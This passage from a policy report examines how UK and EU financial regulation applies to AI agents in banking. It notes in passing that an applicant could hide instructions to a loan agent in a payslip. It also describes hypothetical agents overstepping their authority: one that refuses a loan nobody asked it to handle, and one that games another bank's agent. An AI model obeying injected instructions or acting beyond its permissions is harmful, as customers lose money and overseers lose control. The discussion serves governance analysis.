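Both problems became more pressing as banks began using agents beyond back-office work. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing trials with retail customers in late 2025, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

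### The Consumer Duty

The central rule of the Consumer Duty is that a firm "must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers" (*Principles and SMCR*, part of the documentation for a demonstration lending agent). Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. They must also monitor how customers fare and fix problems, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026).

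Suppose a bank's agent moves idle cash into better-paying accounts, which is one of the uses Reuters describes. A customer tells it to keep her money earning interest. The agent finds £6,000 in her current account and moves £5,000 into savings that pay 4% and allow no withdrawals for three months. A week later, rent and bills of £1,800 leave her £800 overdrawn until she is paid a month afterwards. Over that month the savings earn about £17, while an overdraft at 40% costs her about £27. (The figures are invented.)

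The customer authorised the savings agent and it did what she asked, so a rule that required only her consent would not have been breached. The Consumer Duty still applies, because the bank could see her monthly rent payments and could have foreseen the shortfall. This is the strongest case for the FCA's argument that existing rules can cover agents, since the Duty applies here even if nobody had savings agents in mind when writing it.

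Proving compliance is harder. The law firm Freshfields, in *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), asks whether one-off consent is still enough when AI makes thousands of small decisions over time. If the savings agent reviews the account daily, it makes 365 decisions a year based on one conversation. The bank could ask the customer to renew her consent, but she may approve that request as carelessly as any other. The bank would learn more by checking how many customers go overdrawn soon after a transfer, and whether they did so less often before using the agent.

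### The Senior Managers Regime

Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named person is accountable for each important area of a firm. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the FCA can act against the manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime applies whether the firm built its AI or bought it. Stan (2026) writes in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that senior managers are accountable for the models in their area.

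The regime makes it harder for teams to lose track of who is responsible, and it gives a senior manager a personal reason to ask difficult questions before launch. In the savings example, the head of retail banking might ask how the agent predicts bills, who can stop it and what happens when its supplier updates the model.

It is hard for managers to know whether their oversight of an agent is good enough, because they can't reliably read the model's reasoning and the agent's behaviour may change over time. Freshfields report that firms want clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. Without it, opaque decisions and gradual changes in a model's behaviour could make it harder for the FCA to identify who was really responsible and for managers to show that they kept meaningful control.

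In a 2024 FCA survey that GLACIS cites, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI. That is much vaguer than accountability for what one agent does to customers' savings.

### Operational resilience

Rules on operational resilience require banks, insurers and some other firms to identify their important business services, set the maximum tolerable disruption to each, and show that they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible crisis. An agent can become part of such a service without anyone planning it. If the savings agent stops working overnight, customers can still move their own money, but if it has also replaced the staff and software that handled transfers, the bank may have no other way to make them.

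A bank can prepare for this by keeping a manual route open and practising its use, but it can do much less about which models other firms choose. If most large banks build their agents on the same two or three models, one faulty update could affect all of them at once, even if each bank has a sound plan. Agents built on similar models might also react to the same news by moving customers' money in the same direction.

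Under a separate UK regime for this problem, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, which puts it under the financial regulators' direct oversight. If the supplier breaks their rules, the regulators can impose conditions on it or prohibit it from serving British firms. A prohibition would be hard to use against the supplier of a widely used model, because it would cause much of the disruption that the regime is meant to prevent. Conditions, such as a requirement to give notice of updates, seem more practical.

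### The Mills Review

In January 2026, the FCA began a review of how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. Its executive director Sheldon Mills led the review, which included a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. The FCA published the result on 6 July. According to *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), firms and consumers will probably delegate more financial decisions to AI, which will start transactions as well as recommend them.

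Mills describes this shift with five human roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues use the same names but define the consultant differently. In their scale, the agent leads the planning and asks the user for advice, whereas in the Mills Review the AI weighs the options and the human makes the final decision, according to ICAEW's *Mills Review five AI trends we cannot ignore*. A firm that reports an agent as "consultant level" should therefore say which scale it means. Most of the AI that retail firms had deployed by mid-2026 left people as operators or collaborators.

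One in five British adults was open to AI making decisions for them, but 67% of consumers were highly concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong. People may be willing to let AI decide for them once they know who will compensate them, so firms have a commercial reason to settle this early.

Mills also doubts that a human in the loop is a safeguard in itself. Reviewers need the right information and the ability to question the AI's output, and firms should decide how to record reviewers' challenges. This agrees with IMDA's advice on automation bias. Firms still need these controls as models improve, because they delegate more to better models.

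The review makes seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter | A review of how people use general-purpose AI for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt |
| Strengthen coordination and oversight | Joint work in Britain and abroad on fraud, cyber attacks and shared dependence on AI suppliers |
| Monitor the move to autonomous models | Clarifying how rules on accountability and consumer protection apply as firms delegate more |
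| Scale up the AI Lab | A structured way to assess AI models and systems, with developers and researchers taking part |
| Enable agentic finance | A framework for authorising and identifying agents and holding someone accountable for them |
| Adopt AI in supervision | Tools that sort firms' submissions, test their evidence and help the FCA intervene earlier |
| Develop a public-interest service | Free, trustworthy financial information and guidance through AI |

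*The Mills Review* does not itself change the rules, and it states that decisions on its recommendations rest with the FCA's Board and Executive. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expected the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to stay the same, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI.

The recommendation that the FCA use agents in supervision is important because it can't read the logs of every agent at 45,000 firms, and an annual return would show little about a system whose behaviour changes monthly. Mills called the situation "an arms race" in a Financial Times interview quoted in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. But supervisory agents would bring the same problems into the regulator. The review proposes starting them at the consultant and approver levels, which would keep people in charge of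 decisions about firms.

### A framework for agentic finance

The agentic finance recommendation deals with how banks can recognise an outside agent and check what its owner has allowed it to do. Existing duties, such as the duty to treat customers well, don't give banks a common way to do this.

According to Freshfields, the review considers two approaches most viable. One is a "trusted agent protocol" that firms would follow when they design and deploy agents. The other would add standards for trusted agents to Open Finance. Customers can already share their bank account data with outside apps, and Open Finance would extend this data-sharing to other financial products. The FCA could pursue the two approaches together or one after the other.

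With either approach, a customer's agent might give her bank proof of its identity and of its permission to move up to £500 a month into savings. The bank could then accept a request for £300 and refuse one for £3,000. Without shared standards, each bank has to devise its own test, and an agent accepted by one bank may be rejected by another. MAS is developing its "know your agent" protocol to solve much the same problem.

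Standards would not settle who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake, and Pinsent Masons also consider this question unresolved. According to the review, a firm that cannot allocate responsibility for losses caused by an outside agent will probably ask a person to confirm every step. Customers would then gain little from delegating.

The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with financial firms, technology providers and policymakers but has not set a date. The framework is therefore still at an early stage, although agents are already reaching consumers.

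### Good practice and the November expectations

On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from its supervision, its contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test AI with the regulator's help (FCA, *AI in financial services*, 2026). It updated the publication on 1 December. When outlining the examples, the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026).

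Examples suit the FCA's approach because the FCA can add new ones without consulting on a rule. They show firms one acceptable way to meet a duty without ruling out others. Firms that volunteer to test products with their regulator are probably more careful than average, so other firms may learn more from examples of poor practice found through supervision.

The FCA set out its expectations for agents on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) describes these expectations in detail. A regulated firm should be able to show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. The firm stays responsible when a third party supplies the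 system.

Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents to deal with them. They need to work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and how the customer can get help. The FCA asks them to consider whether to accept any payments instructed by an agent.

Separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to authorise an agent, according to Business Quarter, including approving each transaction and setting limits within which the agent may act. The FCA doesn't prescribe either. In the savings example, a limit on the size of transfers would not have helped much unless it also protected the money needed for bills. A minimum balance of £2,000 in the current account would have prevented the overdraft, and a bank that follows the Consumer Duty could suggest such a limit when the customer sets up the agent.

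### When a technology company needs authorisation

A technology company that only supplies software to a bank can often stay outside the regulatory perimeter. According to Buckingham Capital Consulting, this applies to payments if the supplier does not itself provide the regulated service. The bank then owes the duties to the customer. The position is different when the company offers an agent directly to the public.

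Whether authorisation is needed depends on what the agent does. The table applies the activities in Albu's account to an imaginary personal assistant as its developer adds functions. It is only a rough guide, since the answer in each case depends on the details.

| What the assistant does | Activity that may need authorisation |
|---|---|
| Explains how a tax-free savings account works | Usually none |
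| Gathers data from the user's bank accounts | Information services |
| Tells her which pension fund suits her | Financial advice |
| Finds a lender and submits her application | Credit broking |
| Pays a bill from her bank account | Payment services |

A product may launch with only the first function. Later updates can bring the company inside the regulatory perimeter, which Parliament sets, without changing the product's name or appearance, so one legal opinion before launch isn't enough. The FCA says it will assess agentic products continually as they change, and it rejects the argument that a company needs no authorisation because it calls itself a technology provider.

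Credit broking without permission is a criminal offence under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, according to *Regulatory overview*, from the same documentation as *Principles and SMCR*. That demonstration agent is meant to avoid giving advice, so it lists the lenders that match a user's circumstances and explains the trade-offs without recommending one. It is difficult to keep a language model within this limit, because users will naturally ask which loan it would choose. A developer who relies on the distinction between explaining loans and recommending one should test the agent with that question, phrased in many ways.

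General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose a user tells a browser agent to borrow £3,000 as cheaply as possible, and it compares lenders, picks one and completes the form. The user has received much the same service as a broker would provide, though the developer built a tool for using websites and may not have planned to enter the credit market. The developer could block loan applications, apply for authorisation or argue that the user made the application herself. Making that argument is the cheapest option, and its merits probably depend on how much the agent decided and whether the developer earned a commission.

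The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of financial information and advice from their models, backed by operational safeguards. The safeguards matter most for agents, because a disclaimer can make someone reconsider before taking out a loan but does nothing if the agent has already applied for it.

Companies outside the regulatory perimeter do not owe customers the Consumer Duty. General consumer law still protects people from unfair practices, but ShareSoc's *The Mills Review* notes that the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 contains no equivalent to the Duty and no private right of redress for economic loss. A customer who receives the same poor suggestion from her bank and from a chatbot could therefore have a much stronger complaint against the bank.

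Regulated firms told the review that the rules stop them from offering personalised support that unregulated AI platforms can offer freely. The complaint is partly self-interested, but the difference is real, and it could shift financial guidance towards the companies with the fewest obligations. Extending the regulatory perimeter to every chatbot that answers a question about pensions would also have drawbacks. Developers might respond by making their chatbots refuse such questions, and many people can't afford an adviser instead.

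Mills recommended a study of general-purpose models rather than an immediate extension. The FCA would launch the study within three to six months, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. Mills also suggested that the FCA consider seeking stronger powers over critical suppliers and certain activities outside the perimeter, and under the 2024 Act. Gathering evidence first is sensible for chatbots that only give information. It is less urgent for agents that move money or arrange loans, because existing law often covers those activities, and in those cases the FCA mainly needs to enforce it.

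### Personal agents and the four regulators

One personal agent can fall under several regulators at once. If it reads a user's emails, recommends a credit card and applies for it, it may raise questions of data protection, fair trading and financial regulation. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commission and Ofcom, the communications regulator.

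The Forum's March 2026 paper covered agents in general. According to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*, all four regulators agreed that most agents fall within existing British frameworks. Two weeks later, MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reported that a Forum blog post had found that agents blur liability, consent and user control faster than oversight can adapt. The two positions are compatible, because a data protection law can clearly apply to an agent even when the regulator struggles to establish what the agent did with the data.

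On 30 October, the four regulators issued a joint statement explaining how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators will work together (DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026)). They followed it on 16 November with a letter to ministers that also set out what they expect of companies bringing such agents to market. Some companies had approached the regulators early, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", according to a passage quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026).

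Neither document creates new duties, but in practice they make it harder for a company to claim it thought agents were unregulated. They may help less when two regulators' demands conflict. For example, a detailed log of everything an agent reads would help the FCA investigate a bad loan, but it would also store a great deal of private correspondence. Companies need a joint answer from regulators to questions like this, and the Forum is well placed to give one.

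Loosemore welcomes the regulators' work but criticises the government for publishing no position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. The regulators concentrate on consumers, and a mistake in a benefits claim can matter more than one in a purchase.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA and the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see approach" and concluded that the main public financial institutions were "not doing enough to manage the risks" of AI, as Computer Weekly reported. The committee asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, explaining who is accountable when AI causes harm and how much assurance senior managers need to have. It also recommended that the Treasury designate major AI providers as critical third parties.

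Assurance here means the evidence a manager should have before trusting a system. The committee's demand is reasonable because managers can face personal penalties for failing to meet a standard that nobody has defined. This uncertainty may lead cautious managers to refuse useful agents and careless ones to accept the supplier's test results in the hope that they count as reasonable steps.

Industry partly agrees. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services* reports that members want targeted clarification of how the Consumer Duty and the senior manager rules apply, especially where unregulated technology companies are involved.

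The FCA's best reply is Alder's defence of the principles-based approach. The chair added that the regulator already lets firms test their AI with it, which is more than waiting. Another good argument against a fixed list of evidence is that managers might collect the listed documents and stop thinking about their own agent. Steps that are reasonable for a small broker's email assistant would also be excessive, or far too little, for some other firm's system.

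However, this doesn't fully answer the committee, which asked for practical guidance, not necessarily new rules. The FCA also accepted in its review that managers may struggle to show meaningful control without guidance.

The later publications deal with much of the wider criticism. By December 2026, the FCA had studied the long-term risks, published examples and told technology companies when they may need authorisation. The November expectations also give managers useful headings for their evidence (autonomy, risks and controls). But in Albu's account, they do not specify how much assurance is enough. A manager still has to guess whether a supplier's tests are sufficient, how often to repeat them after an update and how many customers must be harmed before the firm should stop an agent. Good-practice examples can help, but a manager whose agent resembles none of them has to extrapolate.

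The FCA has therefore only partly met the demand, with less than a month left before the committee's deadline. It could go further without abandoning its principles by publishing a few worked cases. In each, it would describe an agent that harmed customers and the records kept by the responsible senior manager, then say whether it would have considered the manager's steps reasonable.

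## European Union: the AI Act, data protection and financial law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a binding law that covers the whole economy, whereas the FCA has chosen not to write rules for AI. The Act has no separate rules for agents. A firm's duties depend on what its AI system is for and whether the firm built it or only uses it. Other laws apply at the same time, and Banque de France (2025) examines how the Act relates to banks' prudential and outsourcing rules, data protection law and two cybersecurity laws.

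Suppose a bank wants an agent to handle personal loan applications. The agent reads each application, asks for missing payslips, checks the applicant's credit record, and approves or refuses the loan. A software company builds the agent on another company's model and sells it to the bank.

### How the Act covers agents

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The loan agent easily meets this definition. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

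The model's developer therefore has its own duties. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses "systemic risk", and developers of models that do must manage the risks of using them in agents.

Some of the Act's rules for AI systems apply to every agent. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, providers must also design agents so that people interacting with them know they are AI, unless this is obvious. Singapore's framework only recommends such disclosure.

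The Act now mentions agents in one place. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of codes for the kinds of AI that outside bodies are competent to assess. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", but does not define the term. This makes little difference to the loan agent, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance.

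### Which agents are high-risk

The Act imposes its strictest duties for AI systems on those it classifies as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, such as medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III. In finance, the list covers creditworthiness evaluations of individuals, and risk assessment and pricing for their life and health insurance. As the law firm CMS notes, an agent's risk class therefore depends on how people use it. The table applies the list to tasks a bank or insurer might give an agent.

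| Agent's task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a person gets a loan | Yes | It evaluates an individual's creditworthiness |
| Price a person's life insurance | Yes | Annex III lists this use |
| Screen applicants for a job at the bank | Yes | Annex III also lists recruitment |
| Decide whether a company gets a loan | Usually not | The credit entry covers only individuals, though a sole trader is one |
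| Look for fraudulent card payments | No | The credit entry makes an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Pay suppliers' invoices | No | Annex III does not list payments |

The high-risk category therefore includes a scoring program that can't move money but excludes an agent that could empty a company's account. This is defensible for a law that aims to protect people's rights and access to services. But the Act's risk classes are a poor guide to an agent's action-space, and a bank that used them to decide which agents to control most tightly would overlook some of the most dangerous.

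There is also an exception for systems that have a listed purpose but don't materially influence the decision. An agent that only puts loan documents in order for a human assessor might qualify because this is a preparatory task. It can't qualify if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their finances or behaviour. The agent could easily start profiling if someone asked it to add a short comment on each applicant's spending. The provider must document why it thinks the exception applies, and the authorities can ask to see this assessment.

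### What the provider and the bank must do

The software company is the loan agent's provider, and the bank is its deployer. Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management process throughout the agent's life. The provider must identify the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and test whether the measures work. Foreseeable misuse would probably include an applicant hiding instructions to the agent in a payslip.

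Article 12 requires the agent to record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened. The Act doesn't specify which of an agent's steps to record. A log containing only the application and the refusal wouldn't show whether the agent had misread a salary on the third of 30 steps. The provider should therefore also log each tool call and its result.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is an unusual requirement in a binding law. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. A human on the loop can be enough if the risks allow it, so the provider and the bank still have to decide where the loan agent needs approval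 triggers.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Finally, it must tell applicants, including those who never dealt with the agent, that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them.

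The bank must also assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, the assessment covers how often and for how long the bank will use the agent, whom it will affect, how people will oversee it, and what the bank will do if a risk materialises. After the 2026 amendments, the bank can reuse relevant parts of its data protection assessment.

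### When the user sets the purpose

The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works for the loan agent, whose provider knows its use in advance, but a general-purpose office agent may get its purpose only when somebody types a request.

The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems makes providers responsible for excluding high-risk uses. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, providers of agentic platforms and other multi-purpose systems should exclude these uses consistently in their technical documentation, marketing and contracts, or the high-risk duties will apply to their systems. A provider can't exclude high-risk uses in its terms and then advertise its agent to lenders.

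If a bank takes an office agent with such an exclusion and configures it to score loan applicants, it has changed the agent's purpose. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes its provider. The bank would then owe the provider's duties as well as its own, including technical documentation for a product it didn't build.

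Less deliberate changes are harder to judge. A loan officer might paste 20 applications into the office agent and ask which applicants are most likely to repay. If managers know about this and let it continue, the bank will struggle to argue that it still uses the agent only for office work. A single request that breaks the bank's policy is a weaker reason to treat the bank as a provider, but the applicants could suffer the same harm.

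The agent may even arrive at a high-risk use without anyone asking for it. Suppose an employee tells it to clear a backlog of customer emails. It finds a loan request, looks at the customer's account, decides she can't afford the repayments and sends a refusal. The provider excluded this use and the employee never chose it, so it is hard to say who changed the agent's purpose. Contract terms alone wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending the email. The bank can prevent the problem much more easily than a court could resolve it, by giving the office agent no access to credit data and no authority to answer loan requests.

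If the customer uses her own agent to compare loans, she has no deployer duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Under the 2026 amendments, a deployer that becomes a provider gets more help from the original provider, which must now supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original provider has no such duty to the bank if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, an exclusion that also keeps it out of the high-risk rules.

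Another amended clause requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools or other components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. A supplier that has ruled out high-risk use may refuse to sign. The bank should therefore get the agreement before it builds anything, and choose another product if it can't.

### Application dates after the 2026 amendments

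The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. Those for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them by 16 months because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibitions, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI (weakened in 2026) |
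| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, including telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August; a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III systems, including credit scoring and insurance pricing |
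| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The high-risk duties apply to a system already in use on the relevant date only after a significant change in its design. If the loan agent goes into service in November 2027, it will not have to meet these duties until such a change, but an identical agent that another provider first launches in January 2028 must comply from the start.

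This grace period could be hard to apply to agents. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether a new underlying model or an extra tool is a significant design change. A new model can alter almost everything an agent does, so it would be odd to treat it as minor. But if every model update ended the grace period, some firms might keep an old model with known weaknesses to avoid the new duties. The Commission could reduce this incentive by stating that security fixes aren't significant design changes.

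### Where financial rules count as compliance

Banks already have to show their supervisors how they govern themselves, control risks and keep records. To avoid making them do the same work twice, the AI Act accepts compliance with some banking rules in place of its own, though these clauses cover less than is often assumed.

| Duty in the AI Act | Who owes it | What a bank can rely on |
|---|---|---|
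| Quality management system | Provider | Financial rules on internal governance count for most of it, except risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents |
| Monitoring the system in use | Deployer | Compliance with internal governance rules counts as compliance |
| Keeping logs | Both | The bank keeps them with the records that financial law already requires |
| Human oversight, input data and notice to applicants | Deployer | No such clause, so the bank must meet the Act's own requirements |

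The monitoring clause refers only to "the monitoring obligation", but the paragraph that contains this obligation also requires deployers to suspend a risky system and report serious incidents. A bank shouldn't assume that its governance rules cover those duties too.

The first and third rows matter to a bank as a provider only if it builds the loan agent or becomes its provider under Article 25. A software company that sells the agent can't use the clauses unless it is also a regulated financial institution. Two identical agents could therefore come with different paperwork if only one has a bank as its provider.

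The 2026 amendments also let the Commission limit the Act's requirements where another EU law already gives equivalent protection, but only for AI in certain regulated products. A bank that finds further duplication in credit scoring can't benefit from this power.

### The European Banking Authority's mapping

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common rules for bank supervision across the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law and published the results in November 2025. It focused on credit scoring of individuals, the main high-risk use in banking. It found no significant contradictions and considered the Act complementary to existing law, which already gives banks a comprehensive framework for managing risk. Banks and supervisors might still need to do some work to combine the two. The EBA saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones.

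This is good evidence that a bank can comply with both sets of rules. A bank's existing checks on a credit model, for example, can supply much of what the Act requires on data and testing. But the EBA compared legal requirements and did not test whether a bank's usual controls work for an agent. Banking law may require a sound process for assessing borrowers without helping the bank work out why its agent asked one applicant for six payslips and another for two. Existing law can also leave gaps without contradicting the Act, as the bottom row of the table above shows.

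### Which authority enforces the Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, the national financial supervisor enforces the Act's high-risk rules for a financial institution's AI system if the system is directly connected with the institution's financial services. The supervisor that already inspects the bank's lending would therefore also examine the loan agent. Another authority would normally be responsible for the agent that screens job applicants, because it has no such direct connection.

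artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces the recital behind this rule, which allows a member state to choose a different authority. It also suggests that supervisors build these checks into their existing procedures. This could spare the bank a second inspection, provided that the supervisor has staff who can examine an agent.

The 2026 amendments added the Commission's AI Office to the arrangement. The Office alone supervises the provider when the same company or group developed both the system and its general-purpose model, except when a financial institution provides the system in connection with its financial services. If an AI developer built a loan agent on its own model and sold it to a bank, the AI Office would supervise the developer and the national financial supervisor would supervise the bank.

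This division sends technical questions to the authority most likely to understand the model, but neither authority may see the whole problem. If the agent starts refusing too many applicants after a model update, the financial supervisor will see the refusals but may need the AI Office to establish what changed. National authorities can ask the Office to act, but it has up to four months to tell them whether it will, and the bank must suspend a risky agent long before then.

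Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The amendments extended these fines to suppliers that fail to cooperate under Article 25.

### Technology suppliers and operational resilience

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to both the loan agent and the payment agent, even though the payment agent falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Since January 2025, DORA has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to manage the risks of their information technology, whether or not it uses AI.

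A bank that buys an agent as an online service must record the contract in a register and remains fully responsible for its own compliance. If the agent supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for leaving the service without disrupting its business. The bank must also test its systems and report major incidents, normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of them.

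European supervisors can oversee critical technology suppliers directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, included 19 suppliers, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company whose main business is developing AI models. If a bank used a model through one of these cloud services, its cloud supplier would be supervised but its model supplier might not be. The British regime for critical third parties has a similar aim.

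DORA is better suited to agents that fail, leak data or come under attack than to agents that run without interruption but make bad decisions. If the loan agent wrongly refuses loans to a thousand people, the bank may have no technology incident to report, even though its customers have suffered serious harm.

### Decisions without real human involvement

Data protection law already covers automated loan refusals. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a loan refusal usually does. A bank can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human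 intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

In the 2023 SCHUFA case, a German credit agency that calculated people's likelihood of repaying argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The ruling could affect agents that divide a task between them. If one agent rates an applicant and an employee almost always follows the rating, the bank can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by arguing that the employee signed off on the decision.

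The French data protection authority (CNIL) and the French AI and Digital Council (CIANum) apply the ruling to agents in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026). They say that human intervention must be real and influence the final decision, so a purely formal approval is not enough. A loan officer who has to confirm 400 refusals in a seven-hour day has about one minute for each, barely enough to read a payslip. Measuring the override rate and response time, as IMDA recommends, would help show whether the officer's involvement is real.

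Article 22 of the GDPR requires a different kind of human involvement from Article 14 of the AI Act. An employee who watches a dashboard and can stop an AI loan agent may satisfy Article 14, but any refusals the agent sends before the employee steps in are still solely automated. To avoid Article 22, a bank needs a person to actually consider each significant decision. If it relies on an exception instead, it needs enough staff to review decisions when applicants ask.

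### The French note on agents and personal data

CNIL and CIANum published their note on 20 July 2026. According to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, the note is exploratory and doesn't set definitive expectations. It is still useful because it relates general data protection principles to how agents work.

The note distinguishes an agent's context from its memory. The context contains the instructions and exchanges for one task and disappears when the task ends. The memory persists, and each agent in a system may have its own. If a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder she shares with an agent, she may be unable to tell whether any agent's memory still stores the information. One agent might also keep using an old address after another has recorded the new one.

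AI agents make several GDPR principles harder to apply. A firm must collect data for specific purposes, use no more than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary, but an agent with access to someone's mailbox and calendar can read everything in them to answer a single question. The person may not know which agent holds her data or which company to ask to correct it. CNIL and CIANum insist that one or more identifiable organisations must still be responsible for the processing.

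They suggest giving each agent a separate memory with a size limit and entries that expire. Like IMDA, they propose human approval for the riskiest actions and a way to stop the agent.

CNIL and CIANum also want users to be able to see, for every task, which data, agents and outside services were involved and in what order. Such detailed records conflict with privacy, but the bank could limit this by logging that the agent opened a particular payslip without copying the payslip into the log. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, so the bank has to consider both laws when deciding how long to keep them. The Commission and the European data protection authorities plan joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, which CNIL and CIANum expected by the end of 2026.

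EU law is weaker on compensation. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on liability for AI in 2025, so national law still decides many claims. The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data, but a person who only lost money because an AI agent refused her a loan would need another basis for her claim.

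### Whether the Act fits agents

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, produced an early analysis of these questions. Staes-Polet (2025) explained in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* that the analysis treats agents as general-purpose models with added software that lets them act. The Act therefore regulates them at two levels, through Chapter V for the models and Chapter III for high-risk systems. The analysis groups possible safeguards into risk assessment, transparency, technical controls and human oversight, and matches them to the Act's articles and to companies in the supply chain.

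*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also distinguishes between companies that fine-tune models and those that integrate them into products. Each extra company makes it more likely that no contract covers a necessary test.

Lawyers at Steptoe emphasise in *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* that agents are already subject to extensive EU regulation. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Panai, Feliciano and colleagues (2026) likewise describe providers as having simultaneous duties under the AI Act, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. On this view, a company's problem is working out how many laws apply, and a new law for agents would make that harder.

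Gardhouse and Oueslati, two members of The Future Society, have since reached a more critical conclusion in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*. They ask how providers should deal with risks that arise only when agents interact, even though no single output is harmful. The code of practice for general-purpose models acknowledges such risks but gives no guidance on reducing them, and it doesn't settle whether the model's developer is responsible for them. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* focuses on agents that belong to different organisations, where no provider controls the whole system. For example, a borrower's agent might learn by trial and error which answers get the bank's loan agent to approve a loan. Both agents could work as intended and still produce a loan that the borrower can't repay.

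Steptoe is right that agents are not unregulated, and the loan agent shows how much existing law can cover. But the critics have the stronger case that the AI Act itself fits agents poorly. Its high-risk category depends on a purpose fixed in advance, and it leaves out agents whose danger comes from their permissions. Financial law fills much of this gap in banking, since DORA and the bank's supervisor cover the payment agent. The gap matters more outside finance, because a retailer or small software company that runs the same agent has no equivalent supervisor.

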